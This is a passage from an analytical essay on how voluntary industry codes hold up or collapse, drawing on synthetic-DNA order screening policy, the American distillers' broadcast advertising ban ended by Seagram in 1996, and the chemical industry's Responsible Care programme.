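The harm a single defector does depends on how many suppliers there are and whether buyers know which one does not screen. If every supplier screened, a buyer would eventually succeed 18 per cent of the time. One unidentified defector among 200 suppliers, roughly the number that sell gene-length DNA worldwide, raises that to 19 per cent. One unidentified defector among ten raises it to 32 per cent, and one that everybody knows about raises it to nearly 100 per cent. The weakest-link view is therefore mostly wrong unless the defector is well known, and a supplier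 that openly abandons screening weakens the protection far more than one that does so unnoticed.

Every legitimate customer finds out whether a supplier asks for proof of identity, and researchers talk to one another. The model relies on ambiguity about which suppliers screen, and that ambiguity may fade even if nobody publishes anything.

### Eighty per cent of what?

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, which would mean that the industry has already reached the 80 per cent target. But the 20 per cent appears to be just the remainder from the consortium founders' old estimate that they held 80 per cent of capacity.

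An attacker can choose which company to order from, so the share of companies that screen matters more than the share of orders screened. A few big firms can screen most of the industry's orders while most suppliers, including small ones an attacker could use, do not screen. The consortium's 36 members are about 18 per cent of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. Some non-members also screen, so the true coverage is higher, but it would have to be several times higher to reach the range where the model shows large gains.

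### The trouble with a list

Publishing the names of companies that screen can reward them, because customers can then choose them, and it gives other companies a reason to start screening. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) called a public list of suppliers that declare their compliance "critical", because research institutions have to know which suppliers they may buy from. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security already kept such a list.

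The same list helps an attacker avoid the companies that screen, so IFP warns against it. IFP prefers a national mandate, under which a buyer has to assume that any supplier in the country may screen, even if some break the rule.

An attacker with a list still can't be sure which companies don't screen, because some unlisted companies screen too. If half of them did, and as effectively as in the example above, an attacker who kept to unlisted companies would eventually succeed 71 per cent of the time. That is well below certainty but well above the 44 per cent at 80 per cent coverage with no list. A list therefore has to draw in a great many new companies to make up for the information it gives attackers. It might well do so. The Sentinel Bio staff themselves spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research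 grants. That sort of pressure would be hard to apply without some public sign of which companies qualify.

### Why companies asked for a law

Companies that screen have asked for regulation because they lose business to companies that do not. Gammack says screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". A law would impose the protocol on outsiders, which members cannot do themselves.

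A universal screening requirement would cost little for companies that already screen, and it would remove the advantage of competitors that don't. This gives those companies a reason to support regulation, whereas industries usually adopt voluntary codes to avoid it. Large companies also have a motive unrelated to safety, since a mandate could burden smaller rivals and new entrants. Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript, two of the consortium's founders, are among the roughly four firms that control much of the bulk market.

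Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, think it poses little danger to small firms. They argue that free screening software is available and that small firms mostly compete on specialised products, for which screening is a minor expense. But if screening costs so little, companies that skip it can't be undercutting the others by much, which weakens the argument that a mandate is needed to level the playing field.

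Nearly all the companies that Hovde and colleagues interviewed said their biggest cost was not knowing how much screening was enough. A company could not tell whether it was spending more than its competitors or whether a regulator would later find its screening inadequate. A clear rule would reduce that cost for both large and small companies.

Checking customers is also getting cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. On a new customer's first order of $70, that would cut the cost of the check from 20 per cent of the price to less than 2 per cent. Cheaper checks make a mandate easier to accept, but they do not replace it, because a company that sees no private benefit in screening has no reason to pay even $1.18. The risk can also seem remote, since there is no known case of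 anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

### Agreeing on what to flag

A mandate needs a definition of a dangerous sequence, and for two decades no government produced one detailed enough to enforce. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, explain that this made even careful companies wary of strict regulation, because they would lose legitimate customers who disagreed with their judgement if they were too cautious and risk government penalties if they were too permissive.

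One proposal is for the industry to write down what it already agrees on. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body formed in 2024, sorts sequences into those a supplier should flag, those it need not flag, and those that are disputed or uncertain. When gene synthesis companies compared their views on a set of test sequences, experts agreed on about 76 per cent and disputed 5 per cent. Scientists knew too little about the rest to classify them. A regulator could begin by enforcing rules for the clear cases, and a company that made an honest judgement about an unclear one would face less risk of liability.

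Beal and Alexanian expect companies to adopt such standards in stages. The makers of screening software and the largest suppliers adopt them first because they see strategic value in shaping the rules. A larger group follows once certification wins customers and reduces uncertainty about future regulation. By then, enforcement carries less political risk, since most companies already comply and would benefit from a law that also binds their remaining competitors. The last group has no commercial reason to adopt the standards, so only the government can make it comply.

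They also give reasons for letting industry go first. Governments lack the staff to assess individual sequences, and officials concerned with security may write rules so strict that they obstruct research. Because the market is global and laws are national, strict early rules in one country could send customers to suppliers in another. These points are sensible, but they come from interested parties. Beal works for Raytheon BBN, which sells screening software, and Alexanian was then at the organisation behind one of the free programs.

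If the main value of early adoption is political, their plan is compatible with the coverage model, in which voluntary gains at low coverage bring almost no security. The first companies to join show that screening works at commercial scale and become a group of firms with an interest in a screening law. Certification is harder to reconcile with strategic ambiguity, because it attracts the second group only if customers can see who has it.

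The plan has made some progress. The new consortium released its first standards by September 2025, covering potential pandemic viruses and regulated toxins, and voluntary third-party testing began the following month. IFP reports that the consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences.

### The June 2026 letter

On 3 June 2026, a long list of scientists, executives and former officials publicly called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the text, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). So did Esvelt, Gammack, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans, who chaired the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's board. Another signatory was the chief technology officer of ATUM, which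 had proposed screening without human review in 2009, when it was called DNA2.0.

The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on present danger "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They also argued that records would let investigators trace a threat that slipped through screening, and that people who know this are less likely to try. Wormuth, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said she signed because voluntary measures "can leave dangerous gaps".

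This request cost the AI executives little because another industry would pay for it. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that firms under competitive pressure may prefer a binding rule to a voluntary one.

### A rule attached to research money

The US government first tried to use its position as a customer to get suppliers to screen. In April 2024, under an executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. To follow it, a supplier had to screen orders, check customers, report illegitimate orders, keep records and protect its data.

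This made the government a gatekeeper, and IFP credits the framework with spreading screening in the United States and abroad. But suppliers only had to attest to their own screening, and later tests found that some companies claiming to screen did not do it well enough.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on the health department's page for the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Specialists disagreed about what still applied. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the order had cancelled the funding requirement and left the future of screening uncertain, but in January 2026 Hovde and colleagues wrote as though funded researchers still had to buy from companies that screen.

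The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rule covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

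Two changes address the weakness that the MIT test exposed. First, NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on the suppliers' word. Second, a researcher who breaks the rules can now lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The violation may also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

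The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it has large gaps. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little more reason to screen than before. A later administration could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the new rules, quotes further reservations from American scientists. Esvelt thought the 50-letter minimum left an opening for a determined attacker, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use. Certification also brings back the problem of the list, because funded researchers will need a way to find out which suppliers qualify.

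### Bills, a state law and plans abroad

Only legislation could cover every American supplier. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would require suppliers to screen orders and customers regardless of who pays. House members introduced a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. By mid-November neither bill had become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was hoping for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

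California moved faster with AB 1864, which received its chapter number on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), the law bars companies from making synthetic DNA in the state, or selling it to customers there, unless they follow the federal framework as revised in September 2024. The penalty is up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a year of violations. The law covers private buyers, whom the federal policy leaves out. But it relies on a framework that the White House replaced five weeks later, and on self-declaration, which the new federal policy abandoned. Each company must also post its declaration on a public website, so an attacker could look for suppliers that had posted none, although those suppliers could not lawfully sell in California.

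Other governments were at earlier stages as of June 2026. The EU's proposed Biotech Act was mostly meant to reduce regulation, but its security provisions included screening. The British government had named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. A British cost-benefit study estimated that each pound spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, mainly from a lower risk of pandemics. That ratio depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of such a pandemic, for which there is little data.

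National laws would still leave many suppliers uncovered. By IFP's count, the United States has 25 per cent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, the EU 11 per cent and China 33 per cent. If the United States and the EU required screening and every company complied, those laws alone would cover 36 per cent of companies, well below the range where the model shows large gains. Adding China would bring coverage to 69 per cent. About a third of the remaining companies would then have to screen voluntarily for coverage to reach 80 per cent.

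Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for selling to American customers might spread screening abroad without a treaty, much as the grant rules influenced the German supplier. These requirements put less pressure on companies that do not need American business. In January 2026, Hovde and colleagues found that only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the US framework, although some others belonged to the consortium and said they screened.

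Even if every firm screened its orders, screening might protect less than its supporters once hoped. The day after the new federal policy appeared, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed it in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* as a big step towards Sentinel Bio's targets. They also wrote that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough on its own, because of advances in assembling DNA from short pieces, and that AI agents might defeat many current screening protocols unless developers update them. They said they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust.

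## Liquor advertising: a code that ended after one firm left

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. The rule came from their trade association, today's Distilled Spirits Council of the United States. In June 1996 Seagram, one of its largest members, began advertising whiskey on a television station in Texas. That November the association dropped the rule.

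The rule began as an attempt to reduce hostility towards distillers. After Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, ended in 1933, distillers had their licences back but doubted that they would keep them. Elizabeth Board, a spokeswoman for the association, explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* that they offered to stay off the radio and later treated television as "radio with pictures". Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and did not make the same promise.

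### Two defectors who changed nothing

In August 1961 Publicker Industries, a Philadelphia distiller that did not belong to the association, advertised bourbon on about 30 stations, two of them television. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) reported that the association knew of no breach by a member. No major distiller followed Publicker in advertising on radio or television for the next three decades.

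Publicker could not buy much airtime, because broadcasters had their own code barring liquor advertising. Most of the stations that accepted its commercials were small and had not signed that code. Some stations that refused told Publicker's agency that they saw nothing wrong with liquor commercials but would stick to the code. Broadcasters feared that such commercials would provoke Congress into banning all alcohol advertising, including for beer and wine.

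Another distiller, Allied Domecq, advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television channels for about five years before Seagram's campaign. *Distillers End TV Ad Taboo in High Spirits* (Associated Press, in the Roanoke Times, 1996) describes this as an exception among the association's members. Few people outside the channels' audience seem to have minded. The ban survived defection by a small outsider and by a member in a small part of the market.

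### Seagram's five months

Thomas Hemphill's 1998 article in the policy magazine Regulation describes a 27-page memorandum from the autumn of 1995, in which Seagram executives considered the risk that stations would reject their commercials. They decided to move quietly onto cable and local channels instead of announcing that they were abandoning the ban. The first commercial ran in March 1996 during an equestrian event on cable. In June, Seagram began daily advertisements for Crown Royal whiskey in Corpus Christi, Texas, on a station whose owner had already experimented with liquor commercials.

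Seagram stayed in the association, so in a sense it was cheating. But it broke the rule in public and defended doing so, which put the other members in the same position as if it had quit.

The association took Seagram's side as soon as the Texas advertisements became national news. Its president, Fred Meister, said that distillers should not suffer discrimination, "nor should we discriminate against ourselves". By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, two other large companies, Brown-Forman and IDV North America, also leaned towards ending the ban. United Distillers, which sold Johnnie Walker, had no plans to advertise but supported Seagram's right to do so. In October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that most members wanted to lift the ban. On 7 November the association's eight-member policy board, representing about 90 per cent of the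 spirits sold in the United States, voted unanimously to do so.

### Why the rule gave way so quickly

The distillers' main competitors had never been part of the agreement. The spirits share of the American alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 per cent between 1970 and 1995, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 per cent, according to Hemphill. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Distillers spent $227.6 million on all advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Jawbones Liquor Manufacturers* (1997).

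Advertising may not explain much of the decline. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits, stricter attitudes to drink-driving and a general move away from strong drinks. But many liquor executives believed the ban put them at a disadvantage. The association's members sold about 90 per cent of spirits, which made up 29 per cent of the alcohol market, so the ban covered only about a quarter of that market. Most distillers seem to have decided they would be better off without a ban, whereas in the example of the six labs, the remaining members still gain by carrying on after the first departure.

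The association also had no real penalty for a member that broke its rules. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* says that when an advertisement violates the later code, a review board "urges" the advertiser to change or withdraw it. The association claimed 100 per cent compliance with the board's decisions over the decades. That is weak evidence that the board could restrain a determined member, because when a firm broke the rule in 1996, the association defended the firm and then repealed the rule.

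The code probably ended sooner because anyone with a television could see who was complying. Other distillers could see that Seagram was advertising and suffering little for it. Seagram said it received about 100 calls about the Texas commercial, with mixed opinions.

Seagram was harder to ignore than Publicker because it was one of the world's biggest distillers. Rivals that kept to the code would have had to stay off television while Seagram built up its brands there. The outcome fits Lenox's view that a scheme depends on its leading members.

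The threat of regulation gave distillers little reason to hold back. In June 1996 Representative Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed writing the voluntary ban into law, which would have left distillers roughly where they already were. If Congress had restricted beer advertising too, they would have gained on their competitors. Chuck Ross, an editor at the trade magazine *Advertising Age*, suggested that Seagram might be counting on this, since either outcome would level the playing field.

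A legal ban had also become less likely. On 13 May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, which made other limits on truthful advertising harder to defend. The ruling came too late to explain Seagram's memorandum of the previous autumn, but it may have reassured the members who voted in November.

The ban would probably have ended without Seagram, but later. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because by then keeping the ban would have left television to Seagram. The other companies' statements in September and October are stronger evidence, as is the association's immediate defence of the Texas advertisements. British distillers gave up a similar voluntary ban at about the same time. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one company's plans for a whisky campaign marked the end of that ban too.

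Still, American distillers had resented the ban for years without breaking it on English-language television. Each had reason to let another company go first and take the criticism, so without Seagram the ban might have lasted several more years.

### Washington objects

President Clinton criticised Seagram in a radio address in June 1996. After the November vote, he compared alcohol companies to cigarette manufacturers and told them to "get back on the ban". Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the decision a big mistake. Reed Hundt, chairman of the broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), urged television executives to refuse liquor advertisements.

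None of this led to a binding rule. Kennedy's bill stalled. In April 1997 Clinton asked the FCC to look into the matter, but in July its commissioners split two to two on whether to open an inquiry, with one seat vacant. The two opponents argued that the FCC lacked authority over the social effects of advertising and that an inquiry would duplicate one at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive advertising. An FTC official had already said it would be hard to justify treating liquor differently from beer and wine.

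Congress asked the FTC to examine the alcohol industry's advertising codes. By 1999, when the agency published its findings, the distillers' code allowed broadcast advertising but barred distillers from aiming it mainly at people under 21. Evans and Kelly (1999), in *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry*, studied eight large beer and spirits companies and concluded that the industry mostly complied with its codes. But those codes only required that more than half of an advertisement's audience be 21 or older. Since just 30 per cent of Americans were under 21, an advertiser could comply and still reach a great many teenagers.

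Only four of the eight companies could show that nearly all their advertisements met even this standard. Two had not obtained the audience figures needed to check. In some weeks, up to 25 per cent of television advertisements at one of the remaining two companies, and up to 11 per cent of radio advertisements at the other, reached a mostly underage audience.

The FTC recommended a stricter audience standard and independent boards to judge complaints. It did not recommend restoring the broadcast ban, and it favoured self-regulation partly because government limits on advertising raise free-speech problems. In 2003 the industry limited the underage share of the audience to 30 per cent. The distillers had replaced a rule that anyone could check by turning on a television with one that required audience data.

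### The networks keep the gate

Distillers stayed off national television after the ban ended because the networks would not sell them time. ABC, CBS and Fox said within days of the vote that they would refuse liquor advertisements. NBC also kept them off its network but let local stations decide. Large cable channels such as ESPN and MTV refused too, and some big radio groups began rejecting liquor advertisements that they had previously broadcast.

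The importer of Jägermeister, a herbal liqueur, set aside $1 million for advertising that winter and tried to buy time during Los Angeles Lakers basketball games. "No one in Los Angeles would take us," its owner said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ad Panel Mulls Voluntary Caps on Hard Liquor Spots*. He had to settle for cable television in San Francisco and a Los Angeles radio station. Seagram made more progress, but mainly through independent stations in smaller markets. It had advertised in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets by April 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising* (1998).

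Hemphill thought that the broadcasters acted out of self-interest. Brewers bought far more television time than distillers could, and a public backlash against liquor advertising might spread to beer. The head of Black Entertainment Television, one of the few networks willing to take liquor advertisements, suspected that the broadcasters did not want to anger the FCC's chairman. The FCC was deciding whether to charge them for new digital channels worth perhaps $10 billion. But it gave them the channels for free in April 1997, and broadcasters kept refusing liquor advertisements for years afterwards. Beer revenue is therefore the better explanation for most of the period.

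The networks could keep spirits off national television without the distillers' consent, and they made money by doing so. The platforms that could check provenance marks on AI output may have a weaker incentive to act as gatekeepers.

### NBC tries and retreats

In December 2001 NBC became the first national broadcast network to accept liquor advertising, in a deal with Diageo, the British owner of Smirnoff vodka. Bauder (2001) reported for the Associated Press that the campaign was to begin with a Smirnoff-sponsored message about designated drivers during *Saturday Night Live*. Ordinary product advertisements would follow. NBC banned drinking in the commercials and anything intended to appeal to minors.

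NBC dropped its plan to air liquor ads in March 2002, after running about 50 of the responsible-drinking messages. The leaders of the commerce committees in both houses of Congress had asked it to reconsider, and hearings were coming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC's Plans for Liquor Ads Have Dried Up* (2002), NBC hoped to earn more than $100 million from liquor, but hearings could have called into question all alcohol advertising, and beer and wine brought the broadcast networks more than $1 billion a year. Congress had been unable to hold the distillers to their ban, but it could influence NBC because the network had other alcohol revenue to lose.

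By then, despite the broadcast networks' refusal, some 400 local stations and 30 national cable networks were carrying liquor advertisements. Local stations, many of them owned by the broadcast networks, had sold liquor companies time during popular network programmes such as *ER*. These advertisements had caused much less controversy than NBC's national plan.

### How spirits advertising grew

Gatekeepers kept most of the restraint in place for about six years. Spending on televised liquor advertisements rose 530 per cent between 1998 and 2002 but reached only $18 million, according to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, a review of research on underage drinking. Brewers spent $972 million on television advertising in 2002, so liquor accounted for less than 2 per cent of combined beer and liquor spending.

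The number of spirits advertisements on cable then rose from 1,973 in 2001 to 46,854 in 2005, and spending on them rose from $5 million to $122 million, according to *Still Growing After All These Years* (2006), by the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth at Georgetown University. By 2009 young people's exposure to spirits advertising on television was 30 times what it had been in 2001, according to Corporations and Health Watch's *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Ads on TV Growing Faster than Adults* (2011). Their exposure to all televised alcohol advertising rose by 71 per cent over the same period, mainly because of spirits advertising on cable.

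It is harder to tell how much harm the old ban had prevented. Evans and Kelly found the research on advertising and drinking inconclusive, although they thought an effect on young people was possible. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, a study of 25 large American markets in 2010, notes that high school students drank more spirits as cable advertising grew, but this does not show that the advertising caused the increase. The ban had also never applied to beer, which many young people preferred.

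Spirits also regained some market share, reaching 35.9 per cent in 2016. Fortune (2017) listed two decades of broadcast marketing among the causes, along with new flavours and a revival of cocktails.

The national networks also eventually accepted liquor advertisements, when they needed the money. During the recession of 2009, CBS ran a vodka commercial during its Grammy Awards broadcast, according to TV Technology's *TV Takes to the Bottle*. ABC, CBS and NBC later began selling late-night airtime to liquor brands. According to MediaPost's *Liquor Ads Win More TV Airtime*, they still ran these advertisements only after 11 p.m., while many cable networks ran them at any hour.

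## Chemicals: a code without penalties

The distillers' ban ended five months after Seagram began advertising in Texas. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code on safety and pollution, has lasted since 1989, although for more than a decade a company could belong and do very little.

The code was a response to the accident at Bhopal, India, on 3 December 1984, when poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies. In the industry's own polls, the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, add that hardly anyone living more than a few miles from a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

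Careful chemical firms suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a vice president of Dow Chemical who recalled learning from Bhopal that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Insurers became reluctant to cover any chemical operations, even those that posed no danger to the public. The US government had also charged every chemical producer a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps, because it could not tell which firms had filled them.

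### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In the late 1990s, the association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 practices, on matters such as pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and chemical transport.

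The codes specified which activities firms had to carry out but set no pollution targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Nobody outside a company checked its compliance. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant saw the individual reports at first. A board member called the association's approach to firms that ignored the code a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one.

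Besides antitrust law, money was an obstacle to penalties. The association depended on its members' dues, and a firm that quit would still benefit from much of its lobbying. Strict enforcement could therefore have driven firms out, reducing the association's income without making those firms any cleaner.

The association applied more pressure over time. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began naming the slowest firms to a committee of its board. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show the ranking to the membership, though not to the public. Members could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had procedures but not whether they worked, and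 the company decided who saw the report.

### Who joined

Worse performers may join a scheme to improve their reputation, which is called adverse selection. King and Lenox looked for it in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987, when the register began, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They classed plants that emitted more than this as dirtier than their peers.

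In 1990, members polluted more than comparable non-members and more often worked in the dirtier branches of the industry. They were also larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students which company and brand names they recognised.

The 1990 pattern is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because the association imposed the code on existing members. That they were dirtier mostly reflects what sort of firm joins a chemical lobbying group. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because they knew about the code when they applied. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than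 other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

Lenox describes a wider comparison, published in 2003, in which he and Nash examined four trade associations' programmes and more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling non-compliant members, and the less successful ones had none. Lenox and Nash could not assign firms to programmes, so they inferred the effect of expulsion from who chose to join. With only four programmes, some other difference between the industries could explain the pattern, and Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation.

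Chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, show how an association can come to expel members. Their association ended three memberships in 1995 because the firms refused to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998. The pressure came from manufacturers, which had to check their distributors under Responsible Care. Distributors grew tired of a different inspection for each supplier and preferred a single strict audit. A manufacturer could also stop supplying a distributor that fell short, but manufacturers had no similar power over one another.

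### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox also tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms once the programme began. They found that members improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996, after allowing for size, fame, line of business and starting level of pollution. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes.

But firms had chosen whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox so called the finding that members improved more slowly "weakly supported". They were more confident that the programme had not made members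 improve faster.

King and Lenox's comparison with the years before the programme is probably more informative, because most members had belonged to the association all along. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. This difference remained when they compared each firm with itself. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the code may have led non-members to improve more than members.

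Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger criticised these estimates because King and Lenox had partly worked out plant sizes from unreliable reports of yearly output. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also accounted differently for the choice to join, using the circumstances of an owner's other plants, which could make the owner more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up in New Jersey, for example, membership costs the company less. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. For a larger sample that included single-plant firms, they relied on facts such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before 1989.

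An early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* examined 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership had no significant average effect. The estimates were consistent with anything from a 2 per cent cut in pollution per employee to a 12 per cent increase. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

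The published estimate deserves some caution because it apparently depends a good deal on the sample and the model. For pollution intensity, which adjusts for a plant's size, it was 15.1 per cent, above the top of the range in the draft. The method also assumes that a company which learns to cut pollution in New Jersey does not use the same knowledge in Louisiana. In the draft's unadjusted figures, members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6 per cent at other firms. However, members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improve faster, so the adjusted comparison is fairer.

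Neither pair of researchers found that the code reduced members' pollution on average, but it may have had other effects. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized chemical companies, where some managers said the code had barely affected them and others called it a "whole new way of thinking". Nearly all the companies had increased their contact with local residents and begun to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals. The code may also have helped to prevent accidents, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied separately.

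### What the code did for share prices

Barnett and King asked whether the programme had reduced the damage that one firm's accident did to the others. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 in which someone was hurt or killed. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they took the other chemical firms in a sample of 735 and compared their share prices over the next five days with the prices they would have expected without the accident.

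Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

The improvement came from smaller losses after accidents at members' plants. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association had cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a non-member. Afterwards that extra loss disappeared. Barnett and King think better information explains this. Members had opened their plants to thousands of tours, spent millions on advertising and improved their joint emergency centre, so people learned less that was new or alarming from an accident.

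Here too, firms had chosen to join, but the results held when Barnett and King compared firms with themselves over time and when they modelled which firms were likely to be members and corrected for it. Timing is a bigger problem, because anything else that calmed investors around 1990 could look like an effect of the programme. They tested one such explanation, that memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no significant effect of the time that had passed. Still, the 0.3 per cent figure rests on very few events, because all of the study's 30,751 observations come from the same 92 accidents, and only 4 per cent of them date from before Bhopal.

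Members' shares were no better protected than non-members', so an outsider got the full financial benefit of Responsible Care without paying dues or filling in forms. Yet unlike the six labs in the example, members did not leave one after another. The association grew from 130 firms in 1990, in King and Lenox's data, to 160 in 1996.

In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), Lenox later used ten years of data to test whether firms joined for a benefit that only members received or to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation, which makes sense for companies such as Dow and DuPont. They were so large and so closely identified with chemicals that much of the industry's reputation was their own.

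The lack of penalties probably helped too. Members that found the code expensive cheated by doing less instead of leaving. When associations became stricter, as the distributors' did, they lost members. *Inside the Velvet Glove* (2021) describes something similar in Canadian mining, where a voluntary programme survived a fall in its benefits to members partly because it relaxed some of its requirements.

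So the code reassured investors, though there was no sign that it made members pollute less. Investors may have been right to be reassured, because a share price reflects expected lawsuits, regulation and lost sales, and the programme may have reduced those by improving the industry's relations with the public. But a firm that values a safeguard for its effect on the firm's reputation can protect that reputation directly and neglect the safeguard. King said in an article by the Tuck School of Business that scholars worry such programmes "may gain undue credence" with regulators and the public.

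King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's inspections, which are backed by a regulator. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because a law required factories to report their emissions, whereas people who score AI companies' pledges depend largely on what the companies choose to publish.

### The industry adds outside auditors

The association responded to its critics by changing the programme. In October 2002, Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, told the student newspaper at Duke University, where Lenox then worked, that the association was taking Lenox's research seriously. He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes that year and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

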